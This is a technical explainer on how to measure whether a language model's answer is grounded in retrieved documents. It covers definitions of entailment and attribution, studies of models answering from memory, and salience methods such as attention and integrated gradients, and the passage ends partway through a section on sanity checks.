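# Measuring whether a language model's answer is grounded in the retrieved context

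## What is groundedness, and why does retrieval make it matter?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A search system first finds documents relevant to the question, and the model then writes an answer with their text in its input. Companies use RAG to let staff query internal files, and AI search products use it to summarise web pages. An answer is *grounded* when it follows from information in the supplied documents and the model used that information to reach it.

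Most of the difficulty is in the second half of that definition, which is about whether the document influenced the answer. Anyone with the document can check whether an answer follows from it, but the answer's text is weak evidence of what led the model to produce it.

This report will reuse the following example. A company handbook contains this text: "Staff hired before 2020 receive 25 days of leave. Staff hired from 2020 on receive 20 days. Dana was hired in 2022." Someone asks how many days Dana gets, and the answer is 20.

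### From question to answer

The name goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words and built a system that looks things up in them. One neural network turns every chunk $z$ into a vector $d(z)$, a list of numbers arranged so that related texts get similar lists. A second network does the same for the question $x$, giving $q(x)$. The retriever multiplies the two vectors together and ranks the chunks by the result:

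$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right)$$

The top few chunks, five or ten in the training runs of 2020, go on to the next stage. This method is usually called *dense* retrieval. The older *sparse* method scores passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) still lists both as standard. Both methods estimate whether a passage will be useful, without checking that it contains the answer.

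Next the system assembles a prompt, the full text that the language model receives. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models attach citations, prints one in full. It contains an instruction about using and citing the document, a one-line document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, the question, and the first words of the answer for the model to continue. The instruction allows the model to answer from its own knowledge when the document is irrelevant, provided it leaves out the citation. Other systems tell the model to use only the documents. The retrieved text in the prompt is called the *context*. For Dana's question, it is the three handbook sentences.

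The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything in the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. With $x$ for the question and instruction, $c$ for the context and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

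$$p(y \mid x, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, c, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Suppose the answer so far is "Dana gets". The model might give "20" a probability of 0.93 and "25" a probability of 0.04, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. (These numbers are invented.) Several tests of groundedness involve editing the context and measuring how the token probabilities change.

### Parametric memory

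A language model can answer many questions without any documents. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that define it, until it predicts text well, which also encodes many facts in them. *Parametric memory* is what the model learned in training and can produce without any context.

This memory still influences the model's output when documents are in the prompt. The same parameters store the memory and process the handbook, and both influences are combined in a single probability distribution. Without the handbook, the model might still give "20" a probability of 0.4, since twenty days is a common leave allowance. So when the model outputs "20" with the handbook present, the token alone doesn't show how much the handbook's second sentence contributed.

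The source of an answer can apparently change in the middle of a phrase. Lewis and colleagues saw an example in the first RAG system. Their generator processed each retrieved passage separately and mixed the resulting distributions, so they could see which passage carried the most weight at each token. When the system wrote a quiz clue that mentioned two Hemingway novels, it gave a high weight to a passage containing the title *The Sun Also Rises* as it produced the word "Sun". After that word the weights flattened out, and no passage mattered much for the rest of the title. The researchers then gave the words "The Sun" to a comparable model with no retrieval, and it completed the title.

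They also looked at questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. The system still got 11.8% of these right, while a system that can only copy from its passages would score zero. Some of those answers may rest on indirect clues in the passages, but many probably came from the model's memory. They list this result among the advantages of generating answers freely, and for a quiz it is an advantage. But for a question about a company's leave policy, it means the system can produce an answer when the policy is missing from its input.

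More recent measurements suggest that models sometimes answer from memory even when the passages contain an answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one, asked the question again, and counted how often the model still gave the original value. Across six open-weight models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of citable claims. Prior knowledge made it more likely. For one model, 13.2% of the claims it could produce without context came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the claims it could not. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models behind commercial assistants, so the rates may not apply to those.

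### Groundedness, truth and relevance

Jung (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs (Part 2)*, calls an output grounded when it follows logically from the relevant information in the context. This definition is narrower than the term suggests because it does not refer to the world outside the context. People often mistake something else for groundedness.

A grounded answer can therefore be false. If the company raised the allowance to 22 days last month and nobody updated the handbook, the answer "20" is grounded but wrong. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Miami Herald in 2026, describes a real case. The podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later he asked Google for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Its AI Overview, the generated summary above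 the search results, put him first and cited the championship, so the answer was grounded in his post even though the post was false.

True answers can be ungrounded too. If a model is asked whether New Year's Day is a public holiday, with only the three handbook sentences as context, it will probably say yes. That is true in most countries, but the handbook doesn't mention it. Often only part of an answer is ungrounded. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, treats correctness and grounding as distinct properties partly because an answer can match the reference and still add claims that the source does not support. For example, a grader looking for the number 20 would pass "Dana gets 20 days, and she can carry five of them over," even though the handbook does not support the claim about carrying days over.

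Groundedness is also different from relevance. "Dana was hired in 2022" follows from the handbook but doesn't answer the question about leave. A reply can also stay on topic, discussing leave and hiring dates, without having any basis in the handbook.

An answer can be grounded even when the retrieval is poor. If the search system returns an old handbook that gives everyone 25 days, a model that answers "25" has used its context correctly, and the fault lies in the retrieval. The opposite also happens, because, as *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) puts it, "retrieval is not automatically grounding". When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among its inductees, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

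These distinctions matter because each failure has a different repair. Improving the search index won't help if the model ignores good passages, and making the model follow its passages more closely will only make it repeat bad ones more reliably. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of invented claims in long conversations, also separates groundedness from retrieval errors, stale training data and faulty reasoning. But its definition is broader than the usual one in RAG, because it counts a claim as grounded if either the documents or the model's parametric memory supports it. Under that rule, a remembered answer about New Year's Day counts as grounded. Anyone comparing published groundedness scores therefore has to check which definition was used for each.

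### What goes missing when an answer bypasses its documents

People build retrieval systems to get answers the model could not give on its own. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual reasons: knowledge that changes over time, specialised knowledge such as a company's own terminology, and private information that was never in the training data. Lewis and colleagues add that people can inspect and revise a collection of documents, which they cannot easily do with a model's parameters. An answer from the model's memory loses these benefits, but it sounds just as confident as a grounded answer and may well include a citation.

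Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed after their training ended. On 8 August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of the pages, and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's own website. That article was also out of date, so the reply alone doesn't show where the model got the name. It may have produced the name from its training and picked a link that agreed, or it may have taken the name from an outdated search snippet. In the second case the answer was grounded in a sense, but in a bad source.

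The same researchers tried to fix this by putting the right page directly into the prompt. On 50 claims about sports, Google's open-weight model gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page among search results, and never when the page was already in the prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b improved only from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49, and in those eight cases it endorsed the outdated claim even though the current fact was in its context.

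The harm is different with private documents, because the model's memory can contain the right answer only by luck. Lee and colleagues describe a personnel department that gives a model candidates' résumés and asks about their qualifications. In one response, the model adds a claim from its parametric memory that is not in the résumé. The claim makes the candidate look better than the résumé warrants, which disadvantages the other applicants. A recruiter who has not read the résumé closely has no way of noticing the error.

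The third motive is checking, and figures are available for Google's widely used AI Overviews. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to run 4,326 factual questions through AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of *correct* answers whose linked pages did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this decline in support. By Oumi's count, only 39% of the later overviews were both correct and fully supported.

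According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the questions behind these numbers came from a test set built to be tricky, and Oumi used its own AI model to judge whether the pages supported the answers. Google disputes the study, arguing that the test set contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, describes a newer analysis that found one claim in nine lacks support in the cited sources. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because Oumi scored whole answers and the newer analysis scored single claims. If an overview makes six claims and each has an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, about half of all overviews will contain at least one unsupported claim.

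Both studies also measure only *support*, meaning that a reader who accepts the source would accept the answer on that basis. They don't measure *dependence*, which requires that the answer would have been different if the relevant information had been different. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with the capital of Germany. A model that finds "Berlin" in a document and cites it produces the same output as a model that already had the answer and cited the document because it matched.

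Whether a system used the document or answered from memory matters when the document changes, even if today's answer is correct and the reader can check it. Suppose the company changes the second sentence of its handbook from 20 days to 22. A system whose answer depended on the handbook will now tell Dana 22, while one that answered from memory will still tell her 20. Its earlier answers were all correct, so they gave no warning of this error.

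### How to score a detector

Many groundedness tests produce a score. Researchers usually use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well that score separates two kinds of cases, such as answers from memory and answers from the context. AUROC is the chance that a test scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

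When Abbas and colleagues used a standard support checker to pick out claims that came from memory, its AUROC averaged 0.51 across their six models, about the same as chance. Even a high AUROC only shows that a detector ranks cases well, and it doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. If only one answer in fifty comes from memory, a detector that ranks well can still raise more false alarms than true ones.

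## What does it take for an answer to follow from the context?

*Evaluating LLMs (Part 2)* requires a grounded output to be a logical consequence of the *causal information* in the context, the part that a reasonable answer needs and follows from. For Dana's question, the causal information is Dana's hire date and the rule for staff hired from 2020 on. The sentence about 25 days isn't part of it, since the answer would still follow without that sentence.

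Half of this causal information contains no leave figure. A system that retrieved only the rule for recent staff would have the right number in its prompt but no basis for giving it to Dana. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from experiments on long conversation histories that useful evidence includes the relations needed to derive a value as well as the value itself. In one test they gave models all the relevant evidence in chronological order, so that retrieval could not fail. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, got 98% of the exact-recall questions right but less than 2% of the "cascade" questions, where a change to one fact alters others that depend on it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 99% and 82% right, respectively.

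Jung also requires the information to bear logically on the answer. A word can strongly influence the output, or have high *salience*, just because it often appeared with the right answer in training. Such a spurious correlation doesn't count towards groundedness.

Jung's definition sets a requirement for the model as well as for its answer. Taken literally, "logical consequence" is a relation between two texts, but Jung also treats an output as ungrounded if it depends on logically irrelevant words.

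### How strict is "consequence"?

The strictest reading is formal deduction. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, gives the definition from linguistics: sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every possible state of affairs in which A is true. In logical notation, the two relevant handbook sentences are:

$$\forall s\,\big[\text{staff}(s) \wedge \text{hired}(s) \ge 2020 \rightarrow \text{leave}(s) = 20\big], \qquad \text{hired}(\text{Dana}) = 2022$$

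Deriving $\text{leave}(\text{Dana}) = 20$ also requires $2022 \ge 2020$, which is arithmetic, and $\text{staff}(\text{Dana})$, which is not in the handbook. Strictly speaking, the deduction fails because Dana could be a contractor or could have left last year, though any reader would assume that Dana is on staff.

Korman, Mack and colleagues argue in *Defining Textual Entailment* that deduction is the wrong standard for ordinary text. It excludes inferences that everyone makes. For example, "There are Algerians in Paris" does not deductively entail that there are Algerians in France, because Paris could have belonged to another country. Deduction also allows absurd inferences, because a contradiction entails every statement. A text claiming that Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York therefore entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas. This is a practical problem for retrieval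 because a search can return documents that disagree. If one handbook gave Dana exactly 20 days and another gave her exactly 22, together they would deductively entail any claim about how many days she gets.

Researchers who build language software use a looser relation called *textual entailment*. A text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This standard definition appears in the guidelines for the Text Analysis Conference's competition for entailment software, *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011).

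Korman and colleagues change this definition in two ways. First, they refer to what a reader would be *justified* in inferring, because people don't draw every inference available to them. Someone who reads that Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath won't think about ablutophobia, the fear of bathing, although the text is good evidence that he doesn't have it. Second, they drop the words "most likely". If John entered a raffle with a million tickets, he almost certainly lost, but the text leaves open who won. Similarly, if the handbook said only that nearly all staff receive 20 days of leave, "20" would probably be right for Dana, but the handbook would not support it.

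Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, designed a test for generated text called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s passes the test for a source P if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The judge first has to work out what the answer states. For example, "20" on its own is neither true nor false, so the judge uses the question to complete it as "Dana gets 20 days of leave" and tests that sentence. The judge also needs to know when the statement was made, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others.

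Their instructions to annotators are strict about small additions. If the document says that the New York subway opened in 1904, the response "late 1904" fails. "Dana gets 20 days a year" also fails, because the handbook never says that the allowance is annual. A judge of textual entailment would probably accept that answer. Strict rules of this kind are still in use. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, with instructions to use no outside knowledge and to accept a claim only when the evidence directly justifies its full meaning.

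### What the reader may add

In practice, nobody can read a text without some background knowledge. The Text Analysis Conference guidelines allow a hypothesis to be entailed by the text and background knowledge together, but not by background knowledge alone. Poliak reprints a relevant example from an entailment dataset. The text is "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany", the hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion, and the label is "not entailed". Many readers know that the hypothesis is true, but the text doesn't establish it.

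The rule is harder to apply to another pair, which Korman and colleagues discuss. The text describes Yemen as an Arab state, and the dataset accepts the hypothesis that its national language is Arabic. A reader who knows only that countries usually have a national language needs the text to draw that conclusion, unlike someone who already knows what people speak in Yemen. Large language models can often supply such facts without the text.

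Support also depends on the audience. A chemist can conclude from "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, but most other people can't, so Korman and colleagues define entailment relative to a group of readers. Researchers can still disagree about a single word. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) judge that "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would make the context sufficient. Korman and colleagues accept the step from Paris to France because they assume readers will naturally think of the European city. A groundedness score therefore depends on which convention the evaluator picks.

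AIS explicitly allows arithmetic in deciding whether a source supports a claim. For example, a source that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and his first solo album's release as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out. Rashkin and colleagues also ask whether running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three *Lord of the Rings* films support a total of 558 for the trilogy. The addition is easy, but the judge must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions.

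Unlike formal deduction, textual entailment limits the number of steps between premise and conclusion. The axioms of set theory entail that every non-prime integer above 1 is a unique product of primes, and one can write the proof so that each line follows obviously from the one before. But someone who searched the web to find out whether this is true and got a page listing the axioms would not have an answer. Korman and colleagues conclude that textual entailment is not transitive, meaning that A can entail B, and B can entail C, without A entailing C.

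In the question sets that Joren and colleagues use, models may have to combine up to four facts, but the context must supply the connections between them. For example, a context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. His birthplace would follow if the context also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Dana's question needs only two steps, finding the rule that covers 2022 and reading off its figure.

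Adding text can also remove support. Korman and colleagues quote *The Giving Tree*, in which "And the tree was happy" is followed by "But not really." In the same way, a fourth handbook sentence might say that Dana works part-time and gets half the usual allowance. The first three sentences alone would support "20", but the whole context would support "10". An evaluation that checks each passage separately could miss this.

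Even with written rules, people disagree about whether an answer follows from its context. In the question-answering study by Rashkin and colleagues, pairs of trained annotators agreed on 89% of attribution judgements. On a sample of 50 answers, individual annotators agreed with the consensus of two experts only 78% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about names. For example, annotators accepted an answer containing "John Mayer" when the document had only "Mayer", perhaps because some of them recognised the singer, but the experts did not accept it.

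### Using everything and adding nothing

An answer can pass all these tests and still leave out something important. In Lee and colleagues' résumé example, one response omits a qualification listed there, which makes the candidate look weaker than they are. The paper's definition of grounding rules out such omissions as well as additions from memory.

They split texts into *atomic facts*, short sentences with one piece of information each. "Napoleon is a French general" becomes "Napoleon is French" and "Napoleon is a general". Let $C$ be the facts in the context, $G$ the facts in it that the question requires, and $P$ the facts in the response. The response is truly grounded when

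$$G \subseteq P \quad \text{and} \quad P \subseteq C$$

This means the response uses all the necessary knowledge and adds nothing from outside the context. Recall and precision measure partial success. Recall is the share of $G$ that appears in the response, and precision is the share of $P$ that appears in the context. The F1 score combines the two as $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$.

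This definition works best when a good answer restates its sources, so it suits a résumé summary better than Dana's question. It also measures completeness as well as groundedness. The reply "Dana gets 20 days" contains neither of the two facts in $G$, so its recall is zero, although most people would call it a perfect answer. The fuller reply "Dana was hired in 2022 and staff hired from 2020 on receive 20 days, so Dana gets 20" has full recall, but its conclusion is not in the handbook. An evaluator who looks for each fact in the context would give it a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8, while one who accepts inferences would give it full marks.

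### When the context does not settle the question

Joren and colleagues call a context *sufficient* for a question if the information in it allows a plausible answer. Applying this definition does not require knowing the right answer, and a context that contains a false answer can still be sufficient. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, the handbook would be insufficient without the sentence about Dana's hire date.

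In their view, the ideal model answers correctly when the context and its own knowledge together are enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. This is more permissive than Lee and colleagues' definition, under which the model may not add its own knowledge.

When the retrieved context doesn't answer the question, a reply can still be reasonable and grounded if it describes the context. "The handbook gives 25 or 20 days depending on the hire date, and it doesn't say when Dana was hired" is a reasonable thing to tell her, and the shortened handbook supports every part of it. *Evaluating LLMs (Part 2)* concludes that in the extreme case of a political document retrieved for a chemistry question, no output could be both reasonable and grounded in the document, but this is true only of outputs that try to answer the question. Replies that describe the context need checking too.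 When Google's AI Overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction, it made a false claim about its sources. Checking that something is absent requires reading the whole context.

When documents contradict each other, the supported answer depends on whether the context gives a reason to prefer one. If one handbook gives 20, another gives 22, and the second states that it replaces the first, the context supports 22. If the context gives no reason to prefer either, the best-supported answer gives both figures with their sources. AIS handles this case well, because "according to the first handbook, 20" and "according to the second, 22" can both be true.

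The models that Joren and colleagues tested in 2024 abstained less often when given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents answered some of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

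However, a model that abstains whenever its context is insufficient will withhold some correct answers. Leading models in the study answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. For others, the context supplied part of the answer and the model's memory the rest. For example, a passage listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to know which role one of them played in a television series. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against using sufficiency as the only criterion for abstaining. By Jung's definition, though, an answer that relies on memory for a fact missing from the context is ungrounded even if it is correct.

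*Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) treats this as a design choice. Under *best-effort grounding*, the system has evidence available but doesn't have to support each claim with it. Under *hard grounding*, it must support, cite, revise or withhold every claim, which makes its answers easier to audit but may leave more questions unanswered when retrieval fails. A quiz player would want best-effort grounding, but hard grounding seems better for Dana's leave, since a confident guess could lead her to book days she doesn't have.

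### Support and dependence

A text can support an answer that the model produced without it. In a control experiment, Rashkin and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions in a conversation without seeing the relevant document, and then asked annotators whether the document supported the answers. Among the answers that the annotators could interpret, the document fully supported 22% to 25%, compared with 87% to 88% for versions that did see it.

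*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the preprint with the Berlin example, combines the two requirements in one definition. A citation is *faithful* if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the claim, and causally affects the claim. Many other papers use "faithful" for support alone. The preprint applied these conditions to the cited statement, which is often a fragment such as "tallest". The published version applies them to the underlying claim, here that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

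They acknowledge that "causally affects" is abstract, and they list two conditions any faithful citation should meet. First, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. This is the condition they later tested. Second, if someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should either give a different answer or reach the same answer another way, such as from memory.

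The second possibility is hard to detect from outside. Suppose an edited document names Munich as the capital of Germany and the model still answers "Berlin". It may have been answering from memory all along, or it may have relied on the original document and turned to memory only because the edited one was so implausible. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

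Support and dependence can each occur without the other:

| | The answer depends on the handbook | The answer does not depend on the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| The handbook supports the answer | "20 days": the model applies the rule for recent staff to Dana's hire date | "20 days": the model gives a common allowance from memory |
| The handbook does not support the answer | "25 days": the model applies the rule for earlier staff by mistake, and would say 26 if that rule said 26 | "Dana can carry five days over": the model repeats a policy common at other companies |

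A check for support would catch both answers in the bottom row, but it can't distinguish the two in the top row, because their text is identical. A check for dependence would separate those two, but on its own it would pass the mistaken "25".

### Three routes to 20

Even an answer that has both support and dependence may not be grounded. Consider three ways in which a model could arrive at "20":

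- (a) It applies the rule for staff hired from 2020 on to Dana's hire date.
- (b) It recalls that 20 days is a common leave allowance.
- (c) It copies the leave figure that stands nearest before Dana's name.

On the original handbook the three give identical answers. They come apart when someone edits it:

| Version of the handbook | (a) Applying the rule | (b) Recalling a common figure | (c) Copying the nearest figure |
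|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recent staff receive 22 days | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| Dana's hire year is 2018 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| The two rules are in reverse order | 20 | 20 | 25 |

In route (b), the context supports the answer, but the answer does not depend on the context. Route (c) has both support and dependence, since the handbook supports "20" and the answer changes to 22 when the handbook's figure does. A citation to the handbook would meet the definition of Wallat and colleagues, because the document supports the claim and causally affects it. But a model that copies the nearest figure ignores the hire date, and would also give 20 days to a colleague hired in 2018 whose name stood in the same place. The order of the sentences determines its answer but has no logical bearing on how much leave anyone gets. Jung excludes this kind of spurious feature.

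What route (c) lacks is dependence on the information that makes the answer follow. The answer should change whenever an edit changes what follows from the context, and only then. Moving Dana's hire year from 2022 to 2023 alters the causal information but not the conclusion, so the answer should stay at 20. If $f(c)$ is the answer that follows from context $c$, and $\hat{y}(c)$ is the answer the model gives, a grounded model satisfies

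$$\hat{y}(c') = f(c')$$

for the original context and for edited versions $c'$ of it. Route (a) does so in all four rows of the table, and route (c) only in the top two.

With only four rows, though, a model could pass them all by giving the lower of the two figures whenever the hire year begins with "202". This shortcut would fail only if the company moved its cutoff from 2020 to 2023, which would entitle Dana, hired in 2022, to 25.

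## Why is an influential word not the same as a reason?

Seeing which words a model relied on would make it easier to catch shortcuts such as copying the nearest figure. *Salience methods* try to measure this reliance by scoring each token in the prompt by how strongly it influenced the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the text. But a word can influence an answer without giving a reason for it, and the scores depend heavily on how they are calculated. Most methods start from either attention weights or gradients.

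### Attention weights

Current language models contain many *attention heads*, components that combine information from different tokens. For each token $i$, a head computes a matching score $e_i$ from that token's vector and the vector at the current position. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

The head's output is an average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by $\alpha_i$. Suppose a head is active just before the model answers Dana's question, and only four tokens have scores large enough to matter. (These numbers are invented.)

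| Token in the handbook | $e_i$ | $\exp(e_i)$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25" | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| "20", the leave figure | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.63 |
| "2022" | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| The last full stop | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.23 |

A heat map of these weights would highlight "20" and leave "2022" almost blank, although Dana's hire year decides which rule applies to her. The model may still have used the year, because earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens, so the vector at the last full stop may contain it. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces outputs back to texts in the prompt, found that attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens such as full stops, and suggests that models use them to collect information about a sentence.

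Some of the attention a word receives may have little to do with its content. Models often give a lot of attention to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is. *AttnComp* (2025) measured this in 16 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and found that the first token's share of attention rose substantially when random documents replaced the retrieved ones.

### Gradients

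A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes very slightly. Here the inputs are the vectors $x_i$ that represent the tokens, and the output $f$ is the model's score for its answer. The method called *gradient times input* multiplies the two:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

To see what can go wrong, replace each vector with a single number that is 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent. Let $a$ stand for the leave figure "20" and $b$ for "2022". Suppose a model that applies the handbook's rule scores the answer "20" as follows:

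$$f(a,b) = 4a \cdot \min(1, 2b)$$

The score is 4 when both tokens are present and 0 when either is missing. When $a = b = 1$, the gradient for $a$ is 4, so "20" gets a salience of 4. But "2022" gets 0, because $\min(1, 2b)$ stays at 1 until $b$ falls below 0.5. This problem is called *saturation*. The evidence about the year is so clear that weakening it slightly has no effect.

A model that ignores the hire year and copies the nearest figure, with $f = 4a$, also gets salience scores of 4 and 0. Gradient times input therefore can't distinguish it from the model that applied the rule.

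*Integrated gradients*, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline $\bar{x}$, which represents missing information, to the actual input:

$$s_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. With a baseline of zero, "20" scores 3 and "2022" scores 1 in the rule-applying model, while they score 4 and 0 in the copying model, so the method separates the two models. But "20" scores three times as high as "2022" in the rule-applying model, even though removing either token would bring the model's output to zero. A positive score for "2022" also doesn't show how the model used the year, because that token is also needed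 for the shortcut from the end of the last section, which gives the lower figure whenever the hire year begins with "202".

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for scores that measure a word's influence. The scores should predict how the output changes when someone changes the input, and the changed input should resemble the model's training data. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe the effect of tiny changes, whereas a person who edits a handbook replaces whole words. Methods that blank out words can fail the second because the resulting text is unlike anything in the training data.

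### Influence without relevance, and relevance without influence

A word can strongly influence a model's answer even if it has no logical bearing on it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists several known cases. Some classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another rely too much on negation words, and some toxicity detectors react to words that name an identity group. A salience method that gives these words high scores is working correctly, because the words did affect the output. Salience scores can therefore be accurate even when the answer isn't grounded in the retrieved context.

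Decisive information can also get a low score, for example when the context repeats it. If the handbook stated the rule for recent staff twice, and each "20" had a matching score of 3.0, the attention weight on each copy would be 0.39 instead of 0.63. *AttnTrace* reports this kind of dilution when several texts in a prompt could each have led to the same output. Methods that delete one passage at a time have a similar problem, because the other copy remains in the context.

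The model may also have learned the information in training. If it would have answered "20" without the handbook, adding the rule to the prompt barely changes its probabilities, even if it does apply the rule. Abbas and colleagues say this is why memorised claims and claims taken from the context look alike once the prompt contains a supporting passage. A low salience score can therefore mean either that the model didn't use the passage or that it used the passage but would have given the same answer without it.

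### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common practice of treating words with high attention weights as the reasons for a model's prediction. They mostly studied small recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included classifying film reviews, answering questions about news stories and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

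Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the effect of leaving out each word. They measured how closely the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets with a recurrent network, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with a simpler network that processed each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network caused the lower agreement, because each of its internal vectors can contain information from every word in the text.

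Then they changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, where changing the weights did alter positive predictions, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis.

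Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected to the second experiment. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so no trained model would produce the weights that someone substitutes afterwards, separately for each text. They also argued that attention only needs to provide *an* explanation, and that finding a second doesn't make the first false.

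In their own experiment, they trained entire networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than those in the earlier search. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple classifier that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews from IMDb, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with all words weighted equally, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights also beat the alternative ones on two of the other three datasets and tied with them on the third. So the original weights contained useful information about which words mattered, even though a network could make the same predictions without them.

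*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the debate over attention relied mainly on experiments rather than theory. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken and identify a part of the weights that has a causal role in the output. But even if they are right, attention would show only where a model got its information. If a model just copied the nearest figure, "20", its attention to that figure would still be a real cause of its answer.

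### Testing the methods on known cases

Salience methods are hard to check because nobody knows the correct scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for image classifiers that don't require them. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and compares the heat maps before and after. The second compares heat maps from a network trained on the true labels with those from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. If a method explains what a network has learned, the maps should be very different in both tests.

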